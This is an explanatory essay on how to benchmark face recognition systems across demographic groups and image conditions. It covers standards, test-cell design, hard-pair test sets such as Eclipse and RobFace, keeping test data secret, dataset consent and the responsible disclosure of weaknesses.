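The 2024 ISO/IEC standard already requires much of this for demographic groups. Before the test, the tester must write down the groups, the error rates of interest, the size of difference that matters, the planned sample size and how to control other factors. The tester must also report how the test conditions differ from those where the system will operate. The standard defines differences between groups as both a subtraction and a ratio, so error rates of 5% and 25% differ by 20 percentage points or by a factor of five. A benchmark should give both, because rates of 0.01% and 0.05% also differ by a factor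 of five, but that difference hardly matters at a gate.

The standard is less helpful on image conditions. It lists eyewear, make-up and changes of pose as relevant but does not discuss them explicitly. The general standard on biometric testing has a clause on reporting performance across factors, according to a contents list from DIN, Germany's standards body. Rules for image conditions would fit naturally there.

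The demographic standard also leaves regulators and buyers to decide what gap is acceptable. According to Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement*, it won unanimous approval and praise from Joy Buolamwini and the head of a face recognition company. That support may have been easier to win because the standard sets no pass/fail limit. ISO/IEC has listed it for revision since early 2025. Burt (2026), in *Input wanted on draft standard update for operational biometric systems testing*, reported in October that the committee was also seeking comments on a draft for testing systems in use.

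NIST's October entry rule for its 1:N evaluation, which Singal reported, sets a limit that keeps weak algorithms out. But a limit on the average error rate would still admit an algorithm that fails in a rare cell. NIST or a buyer could also limit the error rate in the worst cell.

Such a rule would have to allow for chance. If it allowed no errors across 16 cells of 300 pairs each, an algorithm with an FNMR of 0.2% in every cell would pass about once in 15,000 attempts. A fairer rule would reject an algorithm only when the lower confidence limit for its error rate in some cell is above the permitted rate.

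### Searching around a bad cell

When a cell in the 16-cell design has a high error rate, the cause is unclear, because the cell combines five conditions and any one of them, or any combination, could be responsible. The tester can find out by changing one condition at a time. Suppose the bad cell has heads at 40°, light of 50 lux, glasses, 40 pixels between the eyes and a smile. With 300 new pairs for each change, the results might be:

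| Change to the bad cell | FNMR |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Head turned to 0° | 1% |
| Light raised to 500 lux | 2% |
| Glasses removed | 19% |
| 90 pixels between the eyes | 18% |
| Neutral expression | 20% |

These invented figures suggest that the algorithm fails on turned heads in dim light. Glasses, resolution and expression make little difference, so the algorithm probably fails in many other cells of the grid too. The tester can predict which ones and check a few.

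Next, the tester finds the edges of the failure region. If the system works at 20° and fails at 40°, the tester tries 30°, then 25° or 35°. With four levels for each of five factors, every cell has 15 neighbours that differ in only one factor, so testing them all with 30 pairs each takes 450 pairs. The tester then repeats this around each failing neighbour, a method called flood fill, which Ruiz and colleagues used on simulated faces.

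### When a program chooses the hard pairs

Some benchmark builders use a recognition network to pick difficult pairs instead of filling a grid. These tests are small and distinguish well between good algorithms, but their error rates are hard to interpret.

The third set from Wu and colleagues, called Eclipse, covers exposure. Its genuine pairs combine a bright and a dark photograph of one person, and its impostor pairs show two people who are both too bright or both too dark. These are the average accuracies of the 15 networks:

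| Test set | Difficulty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | General | 99.8% |
| CPLFW | Pose | 94.0% |
| Hadrian | Facial hair | 92.6% |
| Eclipse | Exposure | 82.8% |
| ND-Twins | Identical twins | 71.6% |

To check that mugshots were not inherently difficult, the team drew 6,000 random pairs from the same collection, and the networks scored about 99.8% on them. This control rules out the source of the photographs as the cause. It does not isolate the effect of exposure, because the control pairs were random, while Eclipse contains the pairs that were hardest for a network. The hardest pairs among normally exposed mugshots would have made a better control.

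Selecting the hardest pairs may also distort comparisons between groups. On Eclipse, one ArcFace network scored 95% on Black men, 94% on white men, 73% on Black women and 65% on white women. The team kept the 1,000 hardest genuine pairs from each group, but before it limited age gaps and repeated photographs, it had 7,000 candidate pairs for white women and only 1,808 for Black men. The pairs of white women were therefore probably a more extreme selection. This can't explain the whole gap between groups, because there were more candidate pairs for white men than for Black women, and the network still scored far higher on white men.

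For ND-Twins, the team first chose the most difficult pairs, and no network did better than guessing. The team then relaxed the selection so the test would be useful for comparing networks. The resulting 71.6% reflects that decision as well as the difficulty of telling twins apart.

RobFace, a 2025 test suite, takes automatic selection further. It covers eight kinds of change: two kinds of pixel noise, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. It starts from 6,000 pairs of photographs in standard test sets. For glasses, a program adds synthetic glasses to one photograph and adjusts them step by step to make one network perform worse. The program keeps each version that lowers performance more than the previous ones did, so the candidates range from harmless to severe.

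The developers say this produced about 600,000 candidates, although the share they say they usually kept (1.6%) would imply about 146,000. A second program then selected 2,334 of them so that the scores of five networks would match, as closely as possible, their scores under a slow search for failures in each photograph. The slow search averaged between 19 minutes and nearly four hours for each network and kind of change, while RobFace took between 14 seconds and three minutes.

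RobFace's scores had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 with those of the slow search, but these figures cover nine networks, including the five that guided the selection. The average correlation was 0.95 for the networks kept out of the selection, but there were only four of these, or three by another count in the same paper. Unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.95 about one time in 40 with four networks and one time in ten with three. The result held across several kinds of change, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but all the evidence comes from the same few networks.

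One experiment shows why it matters to keep the selection networks separate from the others. When the developers removed two safeguards from the selection program, the correlation for glasses was 1.0 on the five selection networks but −0.83 on the other four, which the test ranked almost backwards. The correlation over all nine was 0.54, and that figure alone would not reveal the reversal.

RobFace is a promising way to rank networks quickly. But its failure rates can be wrong even when the correlation is high, and they are weak evidence of how often travellers with glasses would fail at a gate. People would also need to check that the selected pictures still show the same person.

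### Keeping part of the data secret

Developers tune their algorithms to any test that matters commercially, and a benchmark with a few thousand public pairs is easy to memorize. RobFace demonstrated this by training a network on its public suite, which raised the network's score for glasses from 0 to 0.98. It then repeated the selection with a different random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, and the network scored 0.52 on the new selection.

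A secret seed therefore exposes much of the cheating. The developers attribute the remaining improvement to real robustness gained in training. But the new selection came from the same pool of candidates, so the network had probably trained on other versions of the same faces. Only a test on new people could show how much it had learned about glasses.

Wu and colleagues argue that developers would find it hard to cheat on their test sets, partly because photographs with such extreme differences are rare in training data. A developer could still collect more photographs of men with and without beards. That would be good if it also improved recognition of men outside the test, and testing the algorithm on secret pairs of photographs of other men would show whether it had.

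The tester could publish the photographs of a third of the people for practice and keep the rest secret. An algorithm that does much better on the public third has probably learned those particular photographs. NIST does something similar in its fingerprint evaluation. It withholds the test data from participants, even afterwards, but gives them comparable images from research collections.

Keeping the test set secret becomes less effective if developers can submit without limit, because they can keep whichever version scores better. NIST accepts one submission per participant every four months in its face recognition tests. A benchmark that reports 16 cells needs such a limit even more than one that reports a single average, because each attempt gives developers more information. The tester should also replace some of the people in the secret test set from time to time.

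### Where the photographs come from

Many well-known face datasets came from the web without the consent of the people in them. Microsoft withdrew one of the largest, MS-Celeb-1M, in 2019, and the University of Washington later retired MegaFace. Such data can stay in use after withdrawal, as MS-Celeb-1M has through its cleaned versions, MS1MV2 and MS1MV3. But withdrawal damages a benchmark, because researchers can no longer legitimately test new algorithms on the same data as old ones.

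The sets from Wu and colleagues have a clearer legal basis. The mugshots in Hadrian and Eclipse come from MORPH, a commercial collection of public records, whose owner let the team distribute the selected pictures for free. The owner's permission does not amount to consent from the people arrested. The twins were photographed at a festival for research, and an ethics board's conditions still apply to their pictures. All users must identify themselves and sign an agreement.

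Paid volunteers who agree to this specific use are the best source for a new benchmark. They may withdraw later, as European data protection law allows, so the tester needs to recruit extra people. If 5% withdraw, a cell that needs 300 people should start with 316.

Rare conditions are harder to benchmark. In 2020, Singh and colleagues knew of only one public dataset of faces before and after plastic surgery, and it dated from 2010. The table shows, for several collections, the lowest upper limit on the error rate that a test with no errors could support, counting each person or pair of twins once.

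| Collection | Condition | Size | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR Face | Sunglasses or scarf | 126 people | 2.4% |
| Twins photographs behind ND-Twins | Identical twins | 216 pairs | 1.4% |
| Disguised and Makeup Faces | Disguise or make-up | 410 people | 0.7% |
| IIITD Plastic Surgery | Plastic surgery | 900 people | 0.3% |

Splitting even the 900 surgery patients across 16 cells would leave only about 56 people in each. A perfect result in a cell would then rule out only error rates above 5.2%.

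Synthetic faces can fill some of these gaps if the tester first checks them against real ones. The tester could collect real photographs for a few cells, generate synthetic versions of the same cells and compare the error rates. In the study by Colbois and colleagues, synthetic lighting would have passed this check but synthetic expressions would have failed, so a tester could use generated pictures for lighting and recruit people for expressions. The published table should mark every synthetic cell. Consent remains an issue because face generators usually learn from photographs of real people.

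### Publishing weaknesses

A table showing which cells have high error rates could help an attacker as well as a buyer. Someone who wants to avoid recognition already knows to turn away and cover his face, so publishing the false non-match rate for profile views tells him little he can use. An unexpected combination that causes false matches is more sensitive, because a thief could use it to get into another person's account.

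For such cells, the tester could tell the vendor first and publish after a fixed period, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The table can also describe a deliberate attack in general terms, much as NIST withheld the details of several attacks in its tests of presentation attack detectors. Keeping all the results secret would protect less than it seems to, because attackers can search for failures in open networks themselves. It would also leave the buyer with no way to know about failures that honest travellers keep meeting.

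### Missing conditions and rare ones

No list of conditions is complete, and a limit on the worst-case error applies only to the cells in the design. A benchmark built in 2019 would probably have left out surgical masks and so missed the failures they caused in 2020. The tester can measure this gap by reviewing real rejections. If 60 of 200 travellers wrongly rejected at a gate showed none of the listed conditions, the benchmark misses about 30% of the failures there, and what those 60 have in common may be the next condition to add.

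The opposite complaint is that a benchmark will make buyers worry about cells that hardly ever occur. The worst cell can indeed be a poor guide to what an operator should fix first. Take an airport with 100,000 travellers a day:

| Cell | Share of travellers | FNMR | Wrongly rejected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head at 60°, light from behind | 0.01% | 60% | 6 |
| Glasses, light from one side | 10% | 3% | 300 |

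Moving a lamp would help far more people at this airport than retraining the algorithm on profile views. Another airport may have different lighting and different travellers, so the published results should include the error rate for each cell, which each operator can then multiply by the share of its own travellers in that cell.

The rare cell can still matter for two reasons that the last column does not show. Attackers can choose it deliberately, and some of the six people may fall into it on every trip, such as a traveller whose neck condition prevents her from facing the camera. She needs another way through the gate, and the operator will know to provide one only if someone has tested that cell.
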